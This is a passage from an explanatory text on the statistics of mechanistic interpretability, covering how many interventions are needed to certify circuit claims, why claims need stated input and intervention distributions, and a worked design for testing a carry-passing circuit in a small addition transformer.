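That is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs fail immediately. A pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule it out at the 5% level. Having many pairs to test doesn't mean the researcher needs stronger evidence against each one. If one pair really does suffice, she can wrongly conclude that none does only by ruling out that pair, and the chance of this is at most 5%. But the total number of interventions grows with the number of sets. The same model has about 6.3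 million sets of three heads, so showing that none of them suffices would take at least 12.5 million interventions at this rate.

Researchers often conflate the two claims when they call something "the circuit" for a task. The first claim allows for other circuits of the same size or smaller. He and colleagues established both halves, and therefore an exact size, in only 6 of their 16 model-task combinations.

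### Claims about all inputs

The claim that the network adds correctly on every input also rules out exceptions, but here the possible exceptions are inputs instead of sets of heads. The false mechanism closest to perfect addition makes a single error. There are 501,501 additions with a sum of at most 1,000, so a random test has a one in 501,501 chance of finding that error. About 1.5 million correct answers, drawn with repeats, would favour perfect addition over this mechanism by 20 to 1. Testing every addition once takes a third as many tests and is certain to find any error.

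If the domain has no upper limit, false mechanisms can be arbitrarily close to addition, because the first error can always occur at larger inputs. The information distance is then zero, and no random sample can certify the claim. For large domains, researchers can therefore either prove the claim from the weights, for example with compact proofs or an argument that every column uses the same mechanism, or make a weaker claim about a stated distribution of inputs.

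Claims about interventions need a distribution too. Running all 501,501 sums is practical, but they form about 250 billion ordered pairs of a base and a source. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore defines every score as an average over two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

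Y is the score, between 0 and 1, when the researcher applies intervention I to input X. D and Π are the distributions from which she draws them.

The choice of distribution Π can change the conclusion. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He swapped a random selection of those units between two images, in both the original and the simplified version, and checked whether the two versions still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Calling the simplified version faithful therefore means little without stating the distribution.

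Researchers also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the score is good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. For GPT-2 small's missing-name task, he measured how much of the correct name's lead returned when he restored a circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and 357 samples were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. A circuit of seven heads recovered 95.9% on average and needed 1,545 samples to certify the same minimum.

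The same method lets a researcher look for failures without distorting the score. She draws some interventions from Π and others from where she expects failures, then weights each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the combined mixture. In Asiaee's tests, this worked better for finding failures than for certifying a high score, which in one case took about twice as many samples. He notes that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't establish that the proposed mechanism is correct.

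### A combined design for an addition circuit

Suppose a researcher thinks that a circuit in a small transformer adds column by column. The network takes two whole numbers of up to six digits and outputs all the digits of the sum at once. The domain has 10¹² pairs, too many to run. Before she collects any of the results below, she writes down the domain, the rival explanations and the activation that supposedly holds the carry into each column.

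She then looks for inputs on which the accounts disagree. In 123,455 + 436,545, the last digits produce a carry, and the next three columns each add up to 9, so the carry travels four columns and the answer is 560,000. She replaces the activation that supposedly holds the carry into the hundreds column with the same activation from a source problem, 214,312 + 352,431 = 566,743, in which no carry enters that column.

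| Account | Ordinary answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Each column passes its carry to the next | 560,000 | 559,900 |
| The network works out each carry separately, from all the digits to its right | 560,000 | 560,900 |
| The network works out each carry separately, from only three columns to its right | 550,000 | 550,900 |
| The activation holds the finished answer | 560,000 | 566,743 |
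| The network doesn't use the activation | 560,000 | 560,000 |

The second account is also a general rule for addition, so no number of correct answers could distinguish it from the first. The third is not a general rule, which testing an ordinary sum would show.

For the survey, the researcher divides the domain into seven strata according to how far the longest carry in a sum travels, from no columns to six. Only about one random pair in 220,000 has a carry that travels six columns, so she draws 300 sums from each stratum instead of 2,100 from the whole domain. If the network gets them all right, she can claim a failure rate below 1% in every stratum. As with the pairs of heads, she needs no correction for having seven strata, because if the claim is false, at least one stratum has a failure rate of 1% or more, and the network had less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 of that stratum's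 sums right.

She repeats the swap in every stratum, because the network might pass carries along when they travel one or two columns and use something else for the rest. Each time, she draws a base from the stratum, a column, and a source in which that column's carry has the opposite value, so that the rule always predicts a changed answer. A few swaps would be enough to favour the rule over one rival on those sums, but to make a claim about the whole stratum she needs a success rate. If the true rate is 90% and she wants to certify that it is above 80%, she needs at least 82 swaps per stratum. Certification usually takes several times the minimum, so she plans for a few hundred. A threshold of 80% would also rule out a circuit that uses five of its six carries as the rule says and ignores the sixth. Even with 90% success on the other five, its overall rate would be only 75% if she drew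 the columns equally often.

The controls use the same strata. She swaps in activations from sums with different digits but the same carry, which should leave the answer unchanged if the activation holds only the carry. She also swaps the whole component and repeats any search for the carry's direction on an untrained network. To check localisation, she replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from unrelated sums and measures how often the circuit alone still gives the network's answer. If the network passes the survey in a stratum but fails the swaps, she can claim that it adds correctly there, but not that it does so by passing carries.

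Finally, she uses the account to predict errors. She records the carry activations on several thousand new sums without looking at the answers, and picks out the sums where an activation is about halfway between its usual patterns for "carry" and "no carry". For each, she writes down the wrong answer that a missing or extra carry would produce, such as 550,000 for 123,455 + 436,545. Suppose her account gives each of these sums a 50% chance of producing the predicted wrong answer, while the network fails on 1% of sums in the stratum for any reason. Each predicted error that occurs then favours her account over random failure by at least 50 to 1, while each correct answer counts against it by only about 2 to 1. If a few of the predicted errors occurred and many did not, that would be good evidence that the activation matters, but it would also show that she had overestimated how often an unclear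 carry leads to a wrong answer.
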